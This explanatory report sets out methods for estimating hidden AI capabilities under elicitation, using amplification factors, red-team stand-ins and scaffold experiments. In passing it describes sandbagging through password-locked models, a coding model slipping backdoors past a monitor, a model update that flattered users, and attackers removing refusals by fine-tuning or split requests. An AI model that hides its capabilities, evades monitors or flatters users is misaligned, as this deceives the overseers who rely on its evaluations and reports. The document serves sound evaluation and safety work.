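# Estimating Hidden AI Capabilities When the Effect of Elicitation Is Uncertain

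## What a capability test can miss, and what an amplification factor is

AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run capability evaluations to learn what an AI model can do, including whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. The score depends on the model and on the test conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the available tools, the amount of computation and the number of attempts. The default measurement is the score under a test's standard conditions. Elicitation is any method used after training to bring out more of what the model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several such methods, including prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and a scaffold, which is software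 that takes the model through a task step by step. Elicitation can change a score substantially, and nobody knows in advance exactly how much. An evaluator therefore has to estimate both the capability and the effect of the elicitation.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, gives a clear case. On the leaderboard for one of these games, no frontier model gets past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the company changed two settings in the software around its model GPT-5.6 Sol: the model solved all six levels. The official software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, and it cut off the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead of cutting it.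 Over the whole public set of games the score went from 13.3% to 38.3%. (These percentages measure how few moves the model needs compared with people, so they are not success rates.)

OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested a newer OpenAI model both ways and found the same kind of gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning.

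ARC Prize uses the two results for different purposes. The lower one compares models under identical minimal conditions, and the higher one shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. That seems right for a leaderboard, but the lower result is close to useless for someone worried about misuse, because a person trying to misuse the model will choose the settings that work. Even the higher result may fall short of the best the model can do.

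### Why the default measurement falls short

Poor prompting or poor tools explain the ARC-AGI-3 case. The model could learn the game, but the test software kept erasing what it had learned.

A budget can also be too small. Evaluators usually count computation in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and stop a run when it reaches its token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A failure at a lower limit may therefore mean only that the tokens ran out, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper also found that the effect of a larger budget depends heavily on the test. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added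 about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

A test can also miss success that is too rare to turn up in the sample. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts will see no successes about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power 100 is 0.905). Someone with an easy way to check answers can keep trying. The early code-writing system AlphaCode is the usual example. *Metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from the testing organisation METR, quotes results in which AlphaCode's accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries, and to over 30% with a million.

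Finally, the model may withhold effort, which evaluators call sandbagging when it is deliberate. *The Elicitation Game* showed that this can hide a skill from a test by training models to show a capability only when the prompt contained a password. Ordinary safety training can have a similar but milder effect, making a model refuse or fumble a task it could do.

In a table of results, all of these look the same as a model that cannot do the task. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) criticizes benchmarks in general for not distinguishing a model that lacks a skill from one that has it but fails to apply it.

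### Latent capability

The natural thing to want is a number for everything the model could ever do. No such number can be measured, for two reasons.

A language model gives some probability to almost any sequence of tokens, so with unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, nearly every model can produce nearly every answer. But if each token in a 20-token answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, and nobody will ever see it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, conclude that nonzero probability is too weak a test of capability. They ask what a model can practically produce on a finite budget, and sort behaviours by how hard they are to reach. Some appear under ordinary sampling, some appear only after many samples, and some require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Which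 group a behaviour falls into depends on the budget and the sampling method as well as the model.

The other reason is that people keep inventing better prompts and scaffolds, and they apply them to old models too. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that a developer can have a team act as an attacker when testing a model, but probably no team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

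Latent capability is therefore the performance a model would reach with a stated set of elicitation methods and a stated budget, whether or not the default measurement shows it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score the model would get with better elicitation. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, the gap between the official software and OpenAI's settings is 25 points. The gap could be larger with a wider set of methods.

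Under this definition, two competent evaluators can report different latent capabilities for the same model and both be correct, so a figure means little without its methods and budget. An evaluator's result is also only a lower bound on latent capability, because nobody tries every prompt that a set of methods allows. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that safety measures have to guard against more than the test demonstrated, by an amount that cannot be determined from the test.

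### Revealed or supplied

When elicitation raises a score, the prompt may have revealed a skill the model already had or supplied a new one. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a model that can add but cannot multiply. If the prompt explains how to multiply by repeated addition and includes demonstrations, the model multiplies. They know of no settled way to tell whether the prompt revealed or supplied the skill, and they warn that crediting the model with it can overestimate the model's abilities.

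Tools raise the same difficulty. ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra run its own code while it played, and reasonably describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But the surrounding software provided a place to run code, and Astra wrote the maze solver that ran there, so it is unclear how much of the score to credit to each. Anwar and colleagues mention the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff by what each participant adds on average, but leave open whether it suits this purpose.

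Extra computation is a somewhat easier case than tools. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, separates what a system could do at all from what it does on a given budget. If two situations look identical to a model and call for opposite answers, no amount of thinking will raise its accuracy above 50%, but a tool that lets it tell them apart will. On this account, more thinking can only bring out capability the model already has, whereas a tool can add new capability.

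Fine-tuning, which means further training on a modest set of examples, can surface a skill the model already has or teach it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent skill and an absent one can give the same score before training. They propose measuring how much information training puts into the model. The measure takes the model's error on each example before it learns from that example, subtracts the finished model's error on new examples, and adds up the differences. Suppose a model starts by guessing at a yes-or-no task, an error of 1 bit per example, and ends at 0.1 bits. If it guesses through 10 examples before reaching 0.1 bits, it has absorbed about 9 bits; if it guesses through 10,000, it has absorbed about 9,000. Nine bits is very little information for teaching a skill, so that result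 would suggest the model mostly had the skill already. However, the measure depends on the training procedure, and no particular number of bits marks where surfacing a skill ends and teaching it begins.

For much safety work, evaluators do not need to settle whether a skill comes from the model or the scaffold, because an attacker with access to both can use the skill either way. The distinction matters when the help is scarce, such as a hint that only an expert could write. It also matters when an evaluator wants to apply a result from one model to another. A prompt that spells out a procedure should help any model that can follow instructions, but a prompt that only elicits an existing skill should not help a model that lacks it.

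### Log-odds and the basic relation

An amplifier is a particular elicitation method used to raise measured performance. Its effect is easier to express in odds than in percentages, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Tripling a rate of 10% gives 30%, but tripling 40% would give 120%. If p is the success rate, the odds are p/(1−p), the number of successes per failure, and they can grow without limit. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

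A model that succeeds 20% of the time has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. If a better scaffold multiplies the odds by 6, the new odds are 1.5, which is a success rate of 60%, and the new log-odds are 0.41. The log-odds rise by 1.79 (before rounding), the natural logarithm of 6, because multiplying the odds by a number adds that number's logarithm to the log-odds.

The amplification factor is the number by which an amplifier multiplies performance, on the odds scale unless someone names another unit. With it the basic relation is

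amplified log-odds = default log-odds + log(amplification factor)

This describes amplification exactly in at least one idealised case. Li and Liu analyse training that rewards good answers and penalises drift from the original model. They show that it adds a term to the log-odds between any two answers, equal to the difference in their rewards divided by the strength of the penalty. If every success gets a reward of 1 and every failure gets 0, the training multiplies the odds of success on a given prompt by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. With a penalty strength of 0.5, that factor is e², or about 7.4.

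With retries, however, the factor depends on the success rate of a single attempt. Ten independent attempts at a task with a 1% success rate give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, which multiplies the odds by about 10. Ten attempts at a task with a 20% success rate give an 89% chance, which multiplies the odds by about 33. The relation still holds by definition, but a factor measured on easy tasks will overstate the effect of retries on hard ones.

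The relation can be used in two directions. Projecting up estimates what stronger elicitation would achieve by adding the logarithm of the factor to the log-odds of success under weaker elicitation. Discounting estimates unaided performance by subtracting that logarithm from the log-odds of success with help. For example, if a model succeeds 50% of the time with hints, and the hints multiply the odds of success by 4, then the unaided odds are 0.25 and the unaided success rate is 20%.

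But suppose nobody knows the factor for the hints. A factor of 4 implies an unaided rate of 20%, a factor of 20 implies about 5%, and a factor of 99 implies 1%. All three fit the evaluator's result equally well. Going from 100 runs with hints to 10,000 shrinks the standard error on the 50% from 5 points to half a point, but doesn't help choose among the three. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified. The data determine only the sum of two unknowns, so an increase in one can be offset by a decrease in the other. Projecting up has the same weakness. From a default success rate of 5%, a factor of 3 leads to 14% and a factor of 30 to 61%.

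An evaluator can measure the amplification factor directly by running the same tasks with and without the amplifier, provided both success rates are well away from 0% and 100%. This isn't possible when the stronger scaffold does not exist yet or unaided success is too rare to observe. The evaluator then has to estimate the factor from other tasks or other models and assume that it carries over. The final estimate should include the uncertainty about that assumption, which the full statistical model allows for.

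### The units in which people state factors

Published work rarely reports amplification as a factor on the odds. It most often uses percentage points, which are easy to read but transfer poorly from one setting to another. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gain when they can resubmit answers within a run, up to 999 times. They report the gain in points and as a multiple of the first-submission score. The last two columns below are calculated from those two figures, so they are approximate.

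| Benchmark | Gain in points | Multiple of first score | Implied scores | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 1.11 | 58% to 64% | 1.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10.4 | 1.19 | 55% to 65% | 1.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 14.4 | 1.27 | 53% to 68% | 1.8 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 1.40 | 35% to 50% | 1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.3 | 1.71 | 24% to 42% | 2.2 |

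Resubmission multiplied the success rate by clearly different amounts on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but it multiplied the odds of success by about the same factor on both. Measuring the gain in percentage points would be more misleading near the ends of the scale, since multiplying the odds by 1.8 adds about 13.5 points to a starting rate of 30% but less than 1 point to a starting rate of 1%. However, if the default success rate in the sample is zero, the measured odds factor is infinite.

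*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares very different methods by their equivalent training compute, which is how much more computation training would have needed to produce the same improvement without the method. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain is more than 20. Most of the methods surveyed had gains above 5. AISI cites research that puts the gain "between five and twenty times", but many of the figures in Davidson and colleagues are lower bounds and a few are in the thousands. The paper's figures come from other people's papers on models that are now old, and Davidson and colleagues do not claim high confidence in any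 single figure. Equivalent training compute also doesn't show when a gain is much narrower than the gain from more training, as it is for a calculator that helps only with sums.

Time horizon measures capability as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. AISI used an 80% rate on its cybersecurity tasks. When it raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, a factor of 6. Time horizon is probably the easiest of the units to picture, but it must be converted before it can be used in the basic relation, and the conversion depends on how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. A sixfold increase in horizon means 6 times the odds of success on any given task if the odds halve with each doubling of task length, but 36 times if they fall to a quarter.

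## Deciding whose use of the model the estimate is for

Latent capability depends on a set of methods and a budget, so an evaluator has to choose both before testing. It makes sense to base the choice on who would be using the model. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and their access to compute. One actor may therefore be unable to use an amplifier that another would certainly use.

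### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do itself if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing. The second kind applies, for example, to a coding model that behaves well in every test and then plants a backdoor in real company code.

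To estimate what people could do by misusing the model, the evaluator gives it whatever tools those people could supply. To estimate what the model could do on its own initiative, the evaluator gives it the tools and permissions it will have in deployment, and may fine-tune it in case it is holding back. Both estimates rely on a stand-in that must be at least as dangerous as the real threat. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, can stand in for malicious users. To stand in for the model itself, researchers can set up another model to behave as badly as they think the real one might.

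The post breaks a capability evaluation into four steps:

1. Specify a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code per month.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the real one or contains easier parts of it, such as programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past a monitor.
3. Elicit, for example by having a red team look for the prompts that produce the best attacks.
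4. Extrapolate from the result on the proxy task to a bound on the risk metric.

An elicited score is only a lower bound on a model's latent capability, but it can also be an upper bound, as the post describes it, on what a less skilled attacker could get from the model. Suppose a red team gets a model to succeed 40% of the time. Better elicitation might get 60%, but an attacker who is worse at elicitation than the red team should get no more than about 40%. This upper bound depends on the red team being better at elicitation than the attacker.

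### When a red team can stand in for attackers

For a fixed deployment, where neither the model nor its surroundings change, the post compares the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. Its example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone attackers combined, and each is probably more skilled. Outsiders will publish better scaffolds, but the red team can read the same publications as the terrorists.

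This argument is persuasive about labour, but the record of smaller evaluation teams is a reason for caution. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which later teams did far better than the original evaluators. Meta reported a 5% success rate on one class of software-exploitation problems, and Google's Project Zero then reached 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. Earlier work had reported up to 40% with GPT-4o on a set of hacking challenges, and a later team reached 92% in five weeks.

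Petrov and Volkov, who work at Palisade Research, then ran the comparison by inviting outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions. For the first, Palisade used its own agent to choose 20 challenges, expecting AI to solve about half. Four of the seven agents each solved 19, and an individual had spent 17 hours designing one of those four. In the second competition, an outside team's agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and the best of Palisade's three agents solved 5, so the outside agent's odds of solving a challenge were about 5.4 times as high. Palisade explains that its software couldn't interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required.

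These results suggest that headcount is a poor guide to whether a red team is good enough, though they don't refute Redwood's example, since none of these evaluators had 100 full-time contractors. A large team with an unsuitable scaffold can score lower than one person with a suitable scaffold. An evaluator can check for this by paying outsiders to try to beat the red team's score. Palisade's prize pool for the first competition was $7,500.

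The comparison no longer holds once anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the red team's efforts must then be measured against those of the whole research community. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much outsiders can add. Cursor, which makes coding software, trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on simulated coding sessions. During the reinforcement learning, both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose, which Cursor takes as a sign that the training did more than make the model choose solutions it could already find. The measurements are Cursor's own, but a red team testing Kimi K2.5 before its release would have had to build something like Composer 2 to find out how well outsiders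 could get it to code.

Redwood proposes to handle changing deployments by forecasting improvements in elicitation and re-testing periodically. Each test treats current conditions as fixed, and the developer repeats it as scaffolds and training methods improve. The post adds the condition that the software stays secure on the developer's servers. Otherwise, a re-test can still show that a model has become dangerous, but the developer can't do much about it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month. The forecast therefore has to be good enough before a model's weights are released or stolen.

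### How much further elicitation to allow for

METR (2024), formerly ARC Evals, published a procedure that is meant to account for elicitation methods the evaluator has no time to try. The evaluator elicits the model's capabilities on a development set of tasks, runs the model on a separate test set with a token budget for each task, then scores and combines the runs. The accompanying guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what the model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", without requiring the evaluator to do all of that enhancement. METR writes in its *autonomy evals guide* that it hopes a small, experienced team could do the work within a month.

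The test set is separate because an evaluator who keeps adjusting a scaffold until it solves particular tasks partly fits the scaffold to those tasks. A development score far above the test score suggests that this has happened.

To save effort, the guidelines treat failures differently depending on how easily someone could fix them. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For instance, the agent software may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or submitted its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct the model's spurious mistakes. The evaluator corrects spurious failures even on the test set, by re-running the task with a fix, patching the error and letting the run continue, or counting the run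 as a success.

"Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or can't use information from earlier in the task. The evaluator makes an honest attempt to reduce these on the development set and doesn't correct any that remain on the test set. Other failures involve trade-offs, in which a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less will cause errors elsewhere. The evaluator can correct trade-off failures at test time, as with spurious ones, or work on them only during development.

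The choice of correction can change the score considerably. Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 40 test runs, and 8 of the 28 failures are refusals. The raw score is 30%. Counting the refusals as successes raises it to 50% (20 of 40). If the evaluator instead gets the model to stop refusing and re-runs those 8 tasks, and the model succeeds at the same rate as in the other 32 runs (12 of 32, or 37.5%), it gains 3 successes and scores 37.5% overall. The guidelines permit either treatment. Re-running gives the better estimate, but counting refusals as successes is cautious and takes less work.

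At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR admits that another team might try 100 strategies and find a large gain within a week, so the declaration covers only approaches the evaluators know of. Ideally, another team would try to beat the result, much as Palisade's outside entrants did. METR also calls its categories informed guesses. When it wrote the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the failures fall into these groups.

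Whether a failure is easy to fix also depends on the user. Someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, while someone with only a chat window has to persuade it with prompts.

### The same model for three users

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model can help someone work out why a laboratory procedure failed. In the default measurement, the model scores 20% on a written test of such problems. The developer worries about a novice with a chat window, a funded group that writes its own scaffold, and a thief who steals the weights and can fine-tune them.

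The estimate for novices should come from tests in which novices use the model with follow-up questions, ordinary web searches and whatever tools the chat product offers, but no custom scaffold or fine-tuning. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on biology problems. Access to several language models multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 compared with using the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Yet the novices often did worse than a model by itself. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. In the basic relation, this means that having a novice use the model multiplied the model's odds by about 0.35.

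The opposite happened on Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, although a few participants had found questions from that test online. An evaluator can't treat a model's own score as an upper or lower bound on the score of a novice using it.

It is also hard to extrapolate from a written test to a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work. Access to language models did not improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, though it helped with growing cells. So few people in either group completed the main sequence that the trial can't rule out a useful effect. Both studies used models from 2025, so neither gives a factor that an evaluator could safely apply to a current model.

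For the funded group, the evaluator adds a good scaffold, specialist tools, expert prompts and a large token budget, because scores can keep rising with spending. The number of attempts to allow depends on what the group is trying to do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They note that so many attempts might be feasible for someone searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Asking a model for laboratory advice is closer to the private case, except that the developer can watch for suspicious requests.

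The group can't retrain the model unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, but it may get around refusals by writing clever prompts or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. To account for this, Wallace and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse. The performance of such a version is a reasonable upper bound for the funded group too.

The estimate for a thief includes fine-tuning. Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the attacker they had in mind in unusual detail. This attacker has technical expertise and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect training data on the dangerous subject, and can spend millions of dollars on computation, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then did what such an attacker could do. They trained the model until its refusal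 rate was almost 0%, and trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. Similar training on hacking challenges brought little or no improvement.

The researchers list ways in which they may have done less than the attacker they were modeling could do. Their training data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did no further pretraining to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Cursor's work shows that outsiders do further pretraining when they have a reason to. However, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without the same reduction in biology data, which suggests that restoring the material may bring no quick gain.

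The factors in this example are invented. If having a novice in charge halves the odds, the default estimate of 20% falls to 11%. If the funded group's methods triple the default odds, the estimate for that group is 43%. If the scaffold and fine-tuning together multiply the default odds by 6, the estimate for the thief is 60%.

| Amplifier | Novice with a chat window | Funded group with a scaffold | Thief with the weights |
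|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Yes, at a novice's level | Yes, with expert help | Yes, with expert help |
| Custom scaffold and tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many attempts and tokens | Within the product's limits | Until money runs out or the developer intervenes | As far as hardware allows |
| Getting past refusals | By conversation | By prompts and split requests | By fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on the task | No | Only if the developer sells it | Yes |
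| Methods invented later | Add at the next re-test | Add at the next re-test | Forecast from the start |

### What to write down before testing

Two evaluators working from the same written specification should end up testing for the same thing. It needs to contain:

- The actor: how many people, what they know about the subject and about language models, and what they are trying to do. If the concern is the model's own conduct, the actor is the model in its deployment.
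- Access: the version of the model, whether the actor reaches it through a chat window, through a programming interface or by holding the weights, and which safeguards are running.
- The amplifiers allowed and the amplifiers excluded, with a reason for each exclusion.
- The budget in tokens, money, working time and attempts, including any limit that the risk of detection puts on attempts.
- The risk metric, the proxy task, the rule for success, and which failures the evaluator will correct at test time.
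- The stand-in: who will play the actor, and the evidence that they are at least as capable.
- The date until which the estimate has to hold, and the events that require a new test sooner, such as a much better public scaffold, a new fine-tuning service or a theft of the weights.

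## Measuring how much a scaffold or a prompt adds

After deciding which amplifiers the user could apply, an evaluator can measure what they add by running the same tasks with and without them. The results are hard to interpret because the difference between two scaffolds is often no larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold, and a fault in the test software can have a larger effect than a real improvement.

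### Running the experiment

In its protocol for elicitation experiments, published in July 2025, UK AISI asks its researchers to set a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot, prevent test data from leaking into development, fix egregious failures, and report both positive and negative results.

The baseline should differ from the amplified run only in the amplifier, with the same model version, token budget and scoring code. It should also work properly, because a poor baseline makes any amplifier look good. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, an almost twelvefold increase in the odds of success.

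Using the same tasks in both conditions removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. Suppose a new scaffold raises the number of solved tasks from 60 to 76 out of 200. If both scaffolds solve the same 50 tasks, the new one gains 26 and loses 10. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of those 36 tasks would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. If the scaffolds have only 23 solved tasks in common, the new one gains 53 and loses 37, and the same test gives about 11%. The totals are identical in the two cases, so the evaluator has to keep the result for each task.

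Language models also give different answers on different runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding scaffolds, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software-repair tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, then 13 when the same configuration ran again, even with the temperature set to zero. The largest difference between scaffolds for any of the three models in that experiment was 4 tasks. An evaluator therefore needs to run the baseline at least twice to estimate how large a difference could come from run-to-run variation alone.

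A pilot is a small trial run before the main experiment. It exposes broken tools with little effort, and it shows whether success rates are so close to 0% or 100% that the factor's effect will be impossible to measure. It also helps the evaluator choose the number of tasks. Liu and Han would detect a difference of about 12 points only about half the time with 45 tasks, but with 445 they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

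The tasks in the final measurement must be new to whoever built the amplifier, and the model must not have access to their answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, models had web access, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials the model downloaded the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. An amplifier can also contain answers itself. *The Double Measurement Confound* cites a finding that one of the scaffolds supplied with τ-bench shows the model worked examples that overlap with the benchmark's test set.

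The evaluator should repair trivial failures before comparing scores with and without the amplifier. In a joint pilot exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes gave the same school-level mathematics test but got different scores, because their token limits and their software's methods of extracting the final answer differed. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.8. The evaluator should look for such faults equally hard in both conditions. If only the amplified runs are repaired, the amplifier's measured effect will include the gain from the repairs.

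Researchers at AISI report negative results partly to save colleagues from repeating the work. Publishing them also keeps readers from overestimating what elicitation does, as they would if they saw only the prompts that worked. A negative result is most useful with an interval, because "no significant difference" could mean that the scaffolds are nearly equal or that the experiment was too small to tell. Liu and Han check whether the whole 90% interval for the difference between two scaffolds lies within 2, 3 or 5 points of zero. On their larger set of tasks, the interval was within 5 points of zero in 8 of 12 comparisons.

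The factor by which a scaffold multiplies the odds of success can be much smaller for the average score than for each task. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time on half the tasks and 90% of the time on the rest, and a scaffold multiplies the odds on each task by 4. The success rates rise to 17% and 97%, but the average rises only from 47.5% to 57%, which is a factor of 1.5 in the odds. A regression that estimates a separate difficulty for each task avoids this problem, but it needs several attempts per task or several models. Evaluators who report only the overall factor should say how task difficulty was distributed.

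### METR's study of GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment on how much modest further elicitation might add to a model's capability. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, difficult science questions and rough numerical estimates. The researchers had used none of the tasks to develop their agents. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

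METR began with a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. With it, the base version of GPT-4, which had only its initial training, solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30% (±6). METR then built three more elaborate scaffolds. One used OpenAI's chat format, and another added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. The most elaborate also generated eight possible actions at each step and chose among them with a model trained on 8,947 human ratings. It solved 38% (±6).

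OpenAI's training therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 8, and METR's scaffolds by about 1.4. METR describes its own gain as not statistically significant. The published errors are enough for a rough 95% interval on the factor. Dividing an error in the success rate p by p(1−p) converts it to log-odds, which gives 0.06/0.21 = 0.29 for the simple scaffold and 0.06/0.236 = 0.25 for the elaborate one. The logarithm of the factor is 0.36. If the two errors are independent, then

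log(amplification factor) = 0.36 ± √(0.29² + 0.25²) = 0.36 ± 0.38

so the factor lies between about 0.98 and 2.1. The data are compatible with no effect and with a doubling of the odds.

The errors are probably correlated, because both agents attempted the same tasks and an easy selection would have raised both scores. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to about 1.1 to 1.9. Using the same tasks in both conditions also reduces the number of tasks needed. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 38% needs about 550 tasks per condition if each condition has its own tasks, but only about 220 if the conditions share tasks and 18% of the outcomes change, as in the example with 36 changes in 200.

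METR lists reasons why its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks at a difficulty that would separate these agents, and it kept some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 agent succeed on them, which may exaggerate the differences. It also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. It tentatively concluded that it is hard to greatly improve a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent, but it still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

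Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. An amplification factor can be below 1, so an evaluator who uses a popular scaffold without testing it may suppress the capability they want to measure.

### The cost of choosing the best scaffold

METR built only a few scaffolds. A team that tries many and reports the best score on the test set will find an improvement even if none exists.

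Suppose ten scaffolds all have a true success rate of 30%, and the team tests each on 50 independent tasks. Each score has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the team should expect a best score of about 40%. Luck alone would give an apparent amplification factor of 1.6, larger than the one METR measured. Trying 100 prompt wordings in the same way would give an expected best score of about 46%. More tasks reduce the bias, and with 500 for each of ten scaffolds, the expected best score is about 33%. Testing all ten on the same tasks also helps, because part of the luck is then common to all of them.

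The remedy is to choose the scaffold on development tasks, then run it and the baseline on new tasks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this with ten models and seven scaffolds. With GLM-5.3, the share of general tasks earning full credit differed by 13.5 points between the best and worst scaffolds. But when the researchers chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and scored it on the rest, full-credit rates were only 2.5 to 2.7 points higher than with one scaffold for every model, and average scores barely changed. The comparison isn't exact, because the shared scaffold was presumably a good one, not the worst of the seven. Still, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds is a poor guide to how much an evaluator gains by choosing among them.

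Gundlach, Brown and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best one when the aim is to find a system's maximum capability. That is reasonable for someone trying to avoid underestimating a danger, provided they measure the best scaffold again on fresh tasks.

### How large the factors are

The best-known estimates are still the gains in equivalent training compute that Davidson and colleagues published in 2023, often quoted as 5 to 20 times. In one example, training a checking model on each step of a mathematical solution, instead of only on the final answer, raised a score by 8 points. A larger model, with about 200 times the training compute, had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the training compute.

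The estimates depend heavily on the assumption about how scores rise. The same kind of calculation gives a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark for a model fine-tuned on scientific papers and allowed to vote among several answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high, and point out that a large figure may mean only that extra training does little for that benchmark. Developers also now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models they release, so multiplying a current model's score by a 2023 factor would count some of the same gains twice.

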